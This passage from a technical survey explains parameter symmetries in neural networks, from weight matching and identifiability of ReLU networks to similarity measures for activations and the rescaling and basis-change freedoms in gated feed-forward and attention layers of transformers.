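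Weight matching could not find that correspondence when applied directly to checkpoints from before about epoch 80. It also failed on heavily pruned networks, although the ordering found for the unpruned originals worked for them. Sharma and colleagues trace these failures to the method's reliance on large weights. Matching quality did not change when they removed the smallest weights, but it fell when they removed weights at random. Since rescaling changes which weights are large, this is another reason to fix the scales before matching.

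Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment*, trained a separate neural network to predict a good ordering from two sets of weights. Part of its training objective was a low loss on the path between the two networks. In some runs, they refined the predicted ordering with 1,000 further optimisation steps. The barriers in loss on CIFAR-10 were:

| | No alignment | Weight matching | Activation matching | Learned | Learned and refined |
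|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| VGG11 | 1.27 | 1.56 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| VGG16 | 1.13 | 2.07 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

For both VGG networks, the barrier was higher after weight matching than without alignment, even though weight matching searches for the ordering that minimizes the distance between the two networks' weights. A small distance after alignment therefore doesn't guarantee that the networks in between perform well. Better orderings did exist, since the learned ones gave much lower barriers.

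Horioka and colleagues found a similar gap for neural radiance fields, networks that store a three-dimensional scene and return the colour and density at each point. They aligned networks that had learned the same scene from different starting weights, averaged them, and compared the images the averaged network produced with the true ones. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means better image quality, was 6.2 decibels without alignment and 11.1 with weight matching. They argue that weight matching fixes the pairs of neurons too early, so a mistake in one layer spreads to its neighbours. Their own method goes through the layers from input to output and fixes the pairs gradually, which raised the ratio to 14.4. Activation matching, which needs data, reached 16.2. The comparison covers eight scenes but only one pair of random seeds.

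Reordering is also not enough when models are fine-tuned for different tasks from separately pretrained base models. In *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024) aligned two base models, applied the same reordering to their fine-tuned versions and merged those versions. The merged model was still much worse than one made from versions of a single base, and its activations drifted further from those of the original models with each layer. Correcting the mean and variance of the activations separately for each task improved the result significantly.

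A table of distances between many models needs one common neuron order, but the methods above align only two models at a time. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues aligned networks A and B separately to a third network and then measured the barrier between A and B. It was much higher than after aligning A and B directly, though it fell as the networks became wider. Distances measured after alignment to a shared reference can therefore overstate how different two models are.

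Ainsworth and colleagues align several models by matching each one to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that the average of unaligned networks is a poor target because it usually performs badly, and proposes merging models in pairs and then merging the results. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, aligns all the networks to a shared space, so that matching a unit from the first network to the second and then to the third leads to the same unit as matching it to the third directly.

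### Matching units by the inputs that activate them

Kutomanov compares units by their activation regions. A unit's activation region is the set of inputs for which its weighted sum is positive, and rescaling leaves it unchanged. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the same sample of inputs through both networks and record, for each hidden unit, which inputs activate it.
2. For each pair of units, take the inputs that activate at least one of them, and compute the share that activate only one. This is the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical regions and 1 for regions that don't overlap.
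3. Match the units with the Hungarian algorithm and average the distances of the matched pairs.

Storing and comparing thousands of yes-or-no answers for every unit takes a lot of memory and computation in large layers, so Kutomanov uses a technique called MinHash to replace each unit's list with 512 short codes. The chance that two units have the same code at a given position equals 1 minus their Jaccard distance, so the fraction of positions where their codes differ estimates the distance.

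In the only experiment, Kutomanov trained two networks, each with two inputs and one hidden layer of 32 units, to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse. Both reached about 99 per cent accuracy. The boundaries of units with the same index did not coincide when drawn on the plane. Kutomanov then sampled 16,000 points, slightly more than the 15,823 that a statistical bound required, and matched the units of the two networks. The reported distance between the two hidden layers is 0.1696 with the short codes and 0.1560 with the full lists.

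These averages disagree with the table of matched pairs in the same paper, whose averages are about 0.180 and 0.183. The distances also vary widely between pairs. With the short codes, half of the pairs are less than about 0.10 apart, and the closest pair is 0.004 apart. Two pairs are 0.76 and 0.83 apart, so those units have no real counterpart in the other network. The short codes and the full lists agree on 28 of the 32 pairs.

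The test compares only one pair of networks, each with two inputs and one hidden layer, so it shows little about larger networks. It also has no baseline for the distance between two unrelated networks. That distance would be well below 1, because the Hungarian algorithm picks the best of a huge number of pairings and 32 lines across one square are bound to include some similar ones. Kutomanov forced the incoming weights to have norm 1 throughout training, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method handles different scales, although the argument about activation regions shows that it should.

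A more basic limit is that activation regions ignore how strongly a unit affects the output. Networks A, B and C have identical regions, so the distance between any two of them is 0. A distance of 0 is right for A and B but wrong for C, whose unit 1 has no influence on the output. Kutomanov acknowledges that the measure weights all units equally and ignores leftover units when two layers differ in size. Matching by activation region is therefore better suited to finding corresponding units than to measuring how far apart two functions are.

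### How much is order and how much is scale?

A difference in scale alone can create a barrier. The average of A and B has incoming weights (16.5, 22) and outgoing weight 0.55 for unit 1, and it outputs about 23 at (1, 1), where A and B both output 9. In general, if a unit in one network is a copy of its counterpart rescaled by a, averaging the two multiplies its contribution by

(1 + a)/2 · (1 + 1/a)/2 = (2 + a + 1/a)/4.

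For a = 10 this is about 3, but for a = 2 it is only 1.125, and for a = 1.2 it is 1.008. Modest differences in scale therefore have little effect on the barrier, while averaging unrelated units can destroy both. This fits Pittorino and colleagues' finding that alignment lowered the barriers most.

For distances, the balance depends on how much the scales differ. Take two incoming weight vectors, and suppose that alignment replaces a random partner with cosine 0 by a matched one with cosine 0.4. This borrows the correlation that Jordan and colleagues measured between unit activations, so the numbers are only an illustration. The squared distances are:

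| Lengths of the two vectors | Raw | Aligned only | Scales fixed only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.2 | 2.44 | 1.48 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 7.6 | 2 | 1.2 |

Alignment removes more of the distance than scale fixing in the first row, but scale fixing removes most of it in the second. Two runs of the same training recipe are usually closer to the first case, while batch-normalised networks trained with different settings can be closer to the second.

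Much of the distance remains in both rows after correcting for scale and order. At a cosine of 0.4, the squared distance between matched units is still 60 per cent of that between unrelated ones. This agrees with the large distances between the symmetry-free networks of Lim and colleagues. Two independently trained networks can classify equally well and still have weights that are far apart, however their units are rescaled and reordered, because they compute similar but not identical functions.

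## Does the function determine the weights up to scale and order?

Scale fixing and alignment remove the two freedoms that every ReLU network has. A network is identifiable if every set of weights that computes its function in the same architecture belongs to its equivalence class. After both steps, an identifiable network has the same weights as any network of the same architecture that computes the same function, so any remaining distance proves that the functions differ. Some ReLU networks are identifiable, but others have additional freedoms.

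### Same function, different weights

Even with one hidden unit, the function may not determine the weights up to scale and order. The network f(x) = v·ReLU(wx) outputs zero everywhere both when (w, v) = (0, 0) and when (w, v) = (0, −1). No positive factor turns 0 into −1, so the two are not rescaling-equivalent. Stock and Gribonval's condition that each hidden unit have a nonzero weight on each side is therefore necessary for identifiability. Removing useless units before fixing the scales deals with such cases.

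Other useless units are harder to spot. Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer has incoming weights (−1, −2) and bias −1. Its inputs come from ReLUs, so they are never negative, and its weighted sum is at most −1. The unit therefore always outputs zero, and its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the function. If its outgoing weight is 1 in one network and 100 in another, the unit-norm copies are about 221 apart, although the functions are the same.

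Two units of a layer can also have the same boundary between active and inactive inputs. Stock and Gribonval call such units twins. If two units both have incoming weights (1, 0) and their outgoing weights are 1 and 3, together they contribute 4·ReLU(x₁). Outgoing weights of 2 and 2 give the same total.

Even units with different boundaries can be ambiguous. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

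Reversing the sign of all the incoming weights in ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) gives ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is the same function. At (1, 1), for example, both versions output 2. They agree because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, so reversing the three units subtracts the sum of their inputs z, which is zero here. In the unit-norm form, the weights of the two versions are still 1.87 apart after the best alignment, while each version has a total norm of only 2.65.

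A tiny random change to the weights breaks this last example, because the z's no longer add up to zero. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that networks with one hidden layer fail only in exceptional cases like this one, where some units add up to a single linear function. Random weights avoid these cases with probability 1, so almost every network with one hidden layer is identifiable. In deeper networks, the failures are not confined to exceptional weights, because the never-active unit stays inactive when its weights change slightly.

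### Reading the weights off the boundaries

The main theorems rely on the shape of the function. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of input space, and its slope changes where a unit switches on or off. The function therefore determines where these changes happen, and *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows how to recover the weights from them.

Take two first-layer units that output h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and a second-layer unit with weighted sum h₁ + 2h₂ − 2. The first-layer boundaries are the straight lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. The second-layer boundary has three pieces:

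- where x₁ is negative, h₁ is 0 and the boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1;
- where both inputs are positive, it is the sloping line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2;
- where x₂ is negative, it is the vertical line x₁ = 2.

The boundary bends exactly where it crosses the first layer's boundaries, so it must belong to a later layer. The size of the bend gives the weights. At x₁ = 0, the vector perpendicular to the boundary changes from (0, 2) to (1, 2). The difference, (1, 0), is the weight from the first unit times that unit's incoming weights.

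Rolnick and Körding prove that this method recovers the architecture and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to rescaling and reordering, under two conditions. The boundaries of any two connected units must intersect, and the function must change its linear formula wherever a unit switches on or off. Even under these conditions, the method can fail for a set of networks with probability zero. They also turned the proof into an algorithm that needs only the network's outputs at inputs the algorithm selects. In their tests, it recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

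Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, interpret the theorem more cautiously. They say it guarantees uniqueness only among networks that meet its conditions, so a network that violates them could compute the same function as one that meets them. They also say it doesn't determine on which side of its boundary each unit in the last hidden layer is active, which is the ambiguity in the three-unit example. They remove both limitations for networks without special coincidences among their weights.

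It remains to show that networks meeting such conditions exist for a given architecture. Three results cover progressively more cases:

| Result | Condition on the widths | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Phuong and Lampert (2020) | never increasing from the input to the last hidden layer, which has at least two units; one output | a network whose function determines its weights among all non-degenerate networks |
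| Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) | no layer narrower than the input | a set of positive measure without hidden symmetries |
| Grillo and Montúfar (2026) | input and every hidden layer at least two wide | an open set of weights identifiable among all weights |

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, build a network in which each boundary in one layer has a chain of later boundaries bending at it. Without such crossings, a straight boundary could come from the first layer or a later one, and the function would not determine which. Their abstract describes rescaling and reordering as the only weight transformations that preserve the function. This is correct for transformations that must preserve the function of every network, including the one they build, but it does not mean that every network of that shape is identifiable.

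Grigsby and colleagues define the functional dimension as the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. It is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. The theorem of Grillo and Montúfar also shows that every architecture that meets the width condition reaches this limit at some weights. The question is open for architectures with a layer of a single unit, and Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of them have no identifiable weights.

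### Positive measure does not mean almost all

A set of weights has positive measure if weights drawn at random, say from a normal distribution, land in it with a probability above zero. That probability could be 0.9 or one in a billion, whereas "almost all" requires a probability of 1. For deep ReLU networks, the set of weights that the function determines up to scale and order has positive measure, and so does its complement. The "most" in the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper refers to architectures, not weights.

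They prove that identifiable and non-identifiable weights can each fill an open region of the same weight space. The non-identifiable ones need not contain any superfluous units. Suppose two units in the last hidden layer receive nonnegative inputs h₁ and h₂ and have weighted sums s₁ = h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 and s₂ = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1. Both are always active, so they act as linear units, and their contribution to the next layer is v₁s₁ + v₂s₂, where v₁ and v₂ are their lists of outgoing weights. This equals

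v₁(s₁ + s₂) + (v₂ − v₁)s₂,

so the first unit can compute s₁ + s₂ instead if the second unit's outgoing weights change to match. Two such units can be mixed in a four-dimensional family of ways. Rescaling accounts for two of the dimensions, and the other two are hidden symmetries. With two or more outputs, merging the units into one would generally change the function. The proof covers networks with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer and at least four in the last hidden layer.

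Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick list four ways in which hidden symmetries arise, in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*:

- A unit is never active, and stays inactive when its weights change a little.
- Two connected units are never active at the same input, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later ReLU outputs zero over a whole area and so erases the detail that earlier layers produced there.
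- The signals that reach a unit all lie in a flat slice of the space of possible signals, so its boundary can rotate around that slice without any effect.

The second mechanism can upset scale fixing. With one input x, let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and let

f(x) = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂ − c·h₁ − 1).

The last unit is active only when x is below −1, where h₁ is 0, so every c ≥ 0 gives the same function, even though all the units are useful. But c is part of the last unit's incoming norm. In the unit-norm form, the unit's outgoing weight, which does affect the function, is therefore 1.41 for c = 1 and 100 for c = 100. The path vector also depends on c, because its entry for the path through h₁ and this unit changes from −1 to −100.

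To find out how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick drew 5,000 sets of random starting weights for each of several small architectures. For each network they computed the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights at a large number of random inputs. The rank of the resulting matrix, meaning the number of independent gradients, estimates the functional dimension. If it falls short of the upper limit, some hidden symmetry exists. The input was as wide as the hidden layers, and the share of networks that reached the limit was:

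| | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| Five hidden layers | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries therefore become more common with depth, but they become rarer with width only if the input grows too. When the input stayed at five dimensions and only the hidden layers widened, the share at the limit fell slightly. One explanation Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick offer is that boundaries are more likely to intersect in a space with more dimensions. They also found that the shortfalls tended to cluster at intervals equal to the layer width. They suspect the third or fourth mechanism, because a unit that is never active would create a shortfall of twice the width, and a pair of units that are never active together would create a shortfall of one.

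These figures are for tiny networks before training, and the effect of training was left to later work. The test also detects only continuous changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. It can therefore miss the three-unit example, whose two versions are separate points with no equivalent networks between them.

Checking one layer at a time isn't enough to rule out hidden symmetries. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks in which every pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but the whole network is not. For a class of networks with two hidden layers, called bottleneck networks, they describe all the weights that give the same function, leaving aside exceptional weights. This yields a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two such networks are equivalent.

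### Symmetries of all networks and symmetries of one

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* proves a theorem that answers only part of this question. The theorem concerns a single rule that turns any set of weights in an architecture into another set that computes the same function. If the rule is quasianalytic, a strong kind of smoothness under which its behaviour near one point determines its behaviour everywhere, then it consists of a fixed reordering and positive rescalings.

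This result does not cover individual pairs of networks with the same function. In the last example, raising c from 1 to 100 preserves f, but the same change would alter the functions of other networks in which the two units are active together. A rule could make the change only where it preserves the function and leave all other weights alone. The theorem excludes such rules by assuming that rules are quasianalytic, since a quasianalytic rule that changes nothing in one region changes nothing anywhere. The paper notes that inactive units and zero outgoing weights allow additional function-preserving changes at particular weights, and it assumes identifiability separately for one of its sharper bounds on deep networks.

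### Nearly equal functions with distant weights

Two trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function, so comparing them by their weights requires inverse stability, a stronger property than identifiability. Inverse stability means that if two networks compute similar functions, their weights are also close after accounting for rescaling and reordering of neurons. This property does not hold in general.

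Consider a narrow spike:

f(x) = 100·ReLU(x) − 200·ReLU(x − 0.0001) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.0002).

A spike that rises from 0 to 0.01, falls back to 0, and is 0 everywhere else never differs from the zero function by more than 0.01. But its slope reaches 100, and a network can have a steep slope only if some products of its weights are large. In the unit-norm form, the outgoing weights 100, −200 and 100 put the spike's network at least 245 away from a network whose weights are all zero. In the smallest-norm form, the distance is still at least 28. A spike with a tenth of the height and ten times the slope is closer to the zero function, but its weights are further from zero.

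Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender proved a general version of this, which Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) summarise in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*. For any depth, any practical activation function and any architecture with at least three units in the first hidden layer, there is a sequence of networks whose functions converge uniformly to zero while any weights that represent them grow without limit.

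Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs responded by measuring the difference between functions with a Sobolev norm, which also counts differences in slope, so the spike is no longer close to zero. According to the same summary, they prove inverse stability in this norm for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, under a few conditions on the weights. The result allows for every set of weights that gives the same function, including hidden symmetries. It therefore guarantees that one of these sets is nearby, but not necessarily the one that scale fixing and alignment produce. In 2023, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues still described inverse stability for deep ReLU networks as an open problem.

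Two networks can compute nearly the same function with quite different weights, even when none of the weights are large. For example, if two hidden units have incoming weight vectors of norm 1 that point 0.01 radians apart, then outgoing weights (2, 2) and (3, 1) give functions that differ by at most 0.01 times the length of the input. The weights of the two networks are still 1.41 apart, and reordering the units doesn't bring them closer.

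### Directions that matter only off the data

So far, "the same function" has meant the same output for every possible input. Networks that only have to agree on real data can differ more in their weights. Image pixels, for example, are often stored as nonnegative numbers. On nonnegative inputs, both hidden units of network A are always active or at zero, so its output is 5x₁ + 4x₂. Network G has one unit with incoming weights (1, 4) and outgoing weight 1, and another with incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 4. It also outputs 5x₁ + 4x₂ on these inputs, although the unit-norm copies of A and G are 2.2 apart. The networks do differ at (1, −1), where A outputs 2 and G outputs 4.

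Network A has six weights. Rescaling accounts for two free directions in weight space, and the coefficients 5 and 4 fix two more. Moving the weights along the remaining two directions changes the function only at inputs that the data don't contain.

Stock and Gribonval give a condition under which some finite set of inputs determines a network's weights up to rescaling, at least among nearby weights. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, turned this into a test for any given set of inputs X. Close to a typical θ, small changes do not switch any unit on or off at these inputs, so the outputs obey

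f_θ′(X) − f_θ(X) = α(X, θ)·(Φ(θ′) − Φ(θ)),

where θ′ is a nearby set of weights and the matrix α(X, θ) records which paths are active at each input. A change in the path vector is invisible on X if this matrix turns it into zero. But most changes to the path vector's entries are impossible, because paths share weights. The inputs determine the weights locally if none of the invisible changes is one that weights can actually produce. Backpropagation and the rank of a matrix are enough to check one condition that is necessary for this and another that is sufficient.

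The MNIST network with two hidden layers of 4,000 units has about 19 million weights, while the 60,000 training images give ten outputs each, or 600,000 numbers. More than 18 million independent directions in weight space therefore have no first-order effect on the training outputs, and only 8,000 of them are rescalings. A gradient step does not move the weights along the directions that have no first-order effect at the current weights. Differences between two random starting points along these directions can therefore survive training unless weight decay shrinks them, which would help to explain why independently trained networks stay far apart after alignment.

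### What a large remaining distance proves

If the distance between two networks is zero after scale fixing and alignment, they compute the same function. The reverse holds only if both networks have identifiable weights and the alignment is the best possible one. Nobody can guarantee the best alignment for large networks with several hidden layers. When both conditions hold, a distance above zero proves that the networks give different outputs for some input, but the difference may be as small as the spike's, or occur only at inputs that never arise.

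Without those conditions, even a very large distance doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions, as the free weight c shows. Finding one input at which their outputs differ does prove it. To judge how much of a distance could have no effect on the outputs, it helps to look for units that never switch on and to compute the rank of the output gradients on the data of interest. If the rank is far below the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, the weights can move a long way without changing the outputs on those data.

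## Does the same ambiguity affect activations and transformers?

When weights are hard to compare, researchers often compare activations instead, the numbers that hidden units output for particular inputs. Activations describe what a network does with real data, but they have the same ambiguity as the weights. Rescaling a unit by a factor a multiplies its activation by a at every input. The next layer's weights cancel this factor, but comparing only the hidden layers' activations leaves those weights out.

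The table shows the hidden activations of four rescaled copies of network A at the inputs P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (1, −1). The last two columns give the cosine similarity of the activations for P with those for Q and with those for R.

| Copy | P | Q | R | P with Q | P with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| B | (30, 1) | (40, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.03 |
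| A with unit 1 rescaled by 0.1 | (0.3, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Smallest-norm copy of A | (1.34, 1.41) | (1.79, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 0.69 | 0.73 |

All four copies compute the same function, but P is closer to Q in two of them and closer to R in the other two. Interpretability researchers often use nearest neighbours like these to judge what a layer represents.

### Similarity measures that ignore rescaling

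Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a widely used way to compare the activations of two networks. Its basic version subtracts each unit's mean activation, takes the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs, and measures how well the two networks' tables of inner products agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one factor doesn't change the score, but multiplying different units by different factors does. On the three inputs above, CKA between A and its copy with unit 1 rescaled by 0.1 is 0.62.

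Godfrey and colleagues built measures that ignore exactly the changes a ReLU layer allows. One of them works in three steps:

1. Divide each unit's activations by their norm over the whole dataset.
2. Reorder the second network's units to bring the two sets of activations as close together as possible.
3. Convert the remaining distance δ into a score, 1 − δ/(2√d), where d is the number of units.

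They compared this score with a version that allows any rotation, using 32 pairs of small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds:

| | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling allowed | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Any rotation allowed | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The scores in the first row are lower because a rotation can match activations that no reordering of units can. If every matched pair of units had unrelated activations, δ would be √(2d) and the score would be 0.29, not 0. By the same formula, a score of 0.62 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.71 between matched units, and 0.44 to about 0.38.

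They also joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, with a small trained layer in between. When this layer could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one position. An unrestricted linear layer nearly restored the original accuracy. Two rescaling-equivalent networks would have lost no accuracy with the restricted layer, so scale and order account for much, but not all, of the difference between independent runs. Godfrey and colleagues ran only basic checks of their similarity measures and did not test how well the measures detect differences in function.

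Rescaling doesn't mix units, so a single ReLU unit remains a meaningful object of study. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by counting the units in a 50-layer residual network that respond to a recognisable concept. The count fell when they rotated the activations, but not when they did the same in a version without the ReLU at the end of each residual block, where nothing distinguishes one direction from another.

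### Nearest neighbours can change while predictions stay the same

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 68 per cent accuracy. Cain then multiplied the activations of its last hidden layer by an invertible matrix and the classifier's weights by the inverse, which left every prediction unchanged. For each image, Cain listed the ten images with the most similar activations before and after the change, and the average overlap between the two lists was 0.72.

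The overlap is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An overlap of 0.72 corresponds to lists of ten that share about 8.4 images, so typically about 16 per cent of the neighbours changed. Cain interprets a nearly identical figure from another dataset as a change of 28 per cent. Neighbours changed more when the matrix stretched directions more unevenly. When it stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, the overlap fell to 0.63 and 37 per cent of images had a new nearest neighbour.

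Cain's matrices mix units, which rescaling does not do. Mixing can produce negative numbers, and a ReLU layer can't output those, so the altered network needs an extra linear layer to hold the matrix. The experiment therefore shows how easily neighbour lists change, but it doesn't measure how much they vary between ordinary ReLU networks.

Cain suggests first whitening the activations, a linear change that gives every direction the same variance. Two whitened copies of the same activations differ at most by a rotation, so their cosines agree. But whitening also magnifies directions along which the activations hardly vary. In Cain's experiment on handwritten digits, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening magnified the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. Dividing each unit's activations by their norm is enough to remove the effect of rescaling alone.

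### What activations reveal about the function

Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers often describe a layer by its similarity matrix, which contains the inner product of the layer's activations for each pair of inputs. A high correlation between the matrices of two networks, or of a network and a brain recording, seems to suggest that the two systems compute similar things.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show how weak this inference can be. In a network with one hidden layer, the similarity matrix is a sum with one term per hidden unit. The function-preserving changes they study can add, duplicate or rescale these terms. For example, a new unit with an outgoing weight of 0 has no effect on the output, but its activations can be large enough to dominate the matrix.

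They illustrate this with small networks trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Training produced two families of solutions with nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. They then added a useless unit to a network from one family, duplicated that unit and rescaled both copies. This moved the network's similarity matrix close to that of the other family, while the network still computed exactly the same function.

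They prove that a wider network allows a larger range of correlations, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. If no input is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), a wide enough network can reach correlations arbitrarily close to 1 and −1 with any reference matrix. For n inputs, n(n − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum are enough, which is 44 for ten inputs and 4,949 for a hundred.

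Choosing the equivalent network with the smallest total norm removes this freedom under certain conditions, which network A meets. The useless units disappear, and each remaining unit counts in proportion to its strength. In A, unit 1 has weight 5 in the similarity matrix and unit 2 has weight 2. The smallest-norm copy is therefore a good starting point for comparing activations as well as weights. However, rescaling alone doesn't remove units that cancel each other, such as two identical units with outgoing weights 3 and −3.

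Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, reached similar conclusions for networks without activation functions, then tested ReLU networks. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST and altered its weights until its activations for 1,024 images, displayed together, formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class stayed the same for every training image. This test allowed more freedom than rescaling does, because the outputs could change as long as the predicted classes did not.

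They also found a reason why ordinary networks might avoid such strange representations. Adding random noise to the weights harmed networks with rescaled, duplicated or useless units more than it harmed the original trained networks. For a unit with activation h and outgoing weight v, noise in the outgoing weight causes an error proportional to h, and noise in the incoming weights causes one proportional to v. Rescaling by a multiplies the first error by a and divides the second by a, so extreme scales make one of them large. Rescaling doesn't change the response to any input, so robustness to input noise gives no such protection.

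### Feed-forward layers in transformers

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Every layer adds its output to the token's vector, called the residual stream.

Many feed-forward layers have the same form as the networks above but use GELU, which doesn't allow single units to be rescaled. Once the units of two models are in matching order, the sizes of their activations can therefore be compared directly.

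Many newer language models, including the Llama family, use a gated layer called SwiGLU instead. Each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, a gate w_g and a value w_u, and its activation is

SiLU(w_g·x) · (w_u·x),

where SiLU(z) = z·sigmoid(z). SiLU is not positively homogeneous, so the scale of the gate weights is fixed. But the value enters as a plain factor, so multiplying w_u by any nonzero number c and dividing the outgoing weights by c preserves the function.

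In a gated unit, unlike a ReLU unit, c can be negative. For example, suppose the gate gives 0.5, the value is 6 and the outgoing weight is 2. The activation is 3 and the contribution is 6. With c = −10, the activation becomes −30 and the outgoing weight −0.2, and the contribution is still 6. The sign of a gated unit's response to a topic therefore can't be interpreted without its outgoing weights.

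As with a ReLU unit, the change also affects gradients. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that it divides the gradient of the value weights by c and multiplies the gradient of the outgoing weights by c. A ranking of weights by gradient size therefore depends on arbitrary scales, but the product of a weight and its gradient stays the same.

Koike-Akino applied such changes to real language models from the SmolLM2 and Qwen3 families. The factors were powers of two, which change only the exponent of a stored number and so cause no rounding error. In the strictest tests on SmolLM2, the outputs were identical before and after the changes.

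### Attention heads

An attention layer contains several heads, and each head has four weight matrices: query W_Q, key W_K, value W_V and output W_O. Let X be a matrix with one row per token. A head works as follows:

1. It computes a score for every pair of tokens, X W_Q (X W_K)ᵀ.
2. It divides the scores by a constant and applies the softmax function, which turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1.
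3. It uses these weights to average the rows of X W_V, and multiplies the result by W_O.

The query and key matrices affect the output only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged, because M and M⁻¹ cancel. The value and output matrices have the same symmetry. Zhao and colleagues list both symmetries in their survey.

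For example, let W_Q have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let W_K have rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). If M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the new W_Q has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the new W_K has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The product W_Q W_Kᵀ has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) in both versions. But the query vectors of tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular before the change and have a cosine of 0.71 after it. Distances between query vectors, key vectors or value vectors are therefore arbitrary in such a head, but the attention weights are not.

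This is far more freedom than ReLU units have. A head with 64-dimensional queries and values has 64² free numbers in each of its two matrices M. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, count more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. This fits a model with 12 layers of 12 such heads, which has 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648 redundant dimensions. They also prove that, for typical weights, attention layers have no symmetries besides these basis changes and reorderings of the heads. In tests on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, these changes preserved the outputs up to rounding error, and other changes caused large errors.

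Rotary position embeddings, which Llama and Qwen models use, restrict the freedom between query and key. They group the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. M must commute with these rotations. Wang and Wang find that this usually leaves one rotation and one scale factor per pair, which gives a 64-dimensional head 64 free numbers between query and key instead of 4,096. The values don't rotate with position, so the freedom between value and output stays the same.

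In some models, each group of query heads shares one set of keys and values. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that all heads in a group must then use the same change of value basis.

### Rotating the residual stream

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, describe a further symmetry that involves all the layers together. Many transformers normalise each token's vector before a layer reads it, dividing it by its root-mean-square size and multiplying each coordinate by a trained gain. Once the gains are moved into the weights that follow, applying one rotation to the entire residual stream leaves the function unchanged, provided every layer that reads from or writes to the stream compensates. Scaling the whole stream by a common factor also leaves the function unchanged, because the normalisation removes that factor.

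The rotation of the residual stream has to be the same in every layer. An uneven stretch would change the vectors' sizes and therefore the normalised result. Ordinary CKA ignores only rotations and uniform scaling, so it suits the residual stream much better than it does a layer of ReLU or gated units. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean over the coordinates, so comparisons of models that use it should subtract that mean first.

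The last layer has one more freedom. Softmax probabilities don't change if every score rises by the same amount, so adding one vector to the output weights of every token leaves the predictions unchanged. The table lists what remains safe to interpret in each part of a model:

| Component | Free changes, besides order | Unaffected quantities |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | any positive factor | whether the unit is on; activation times outgoing weights |
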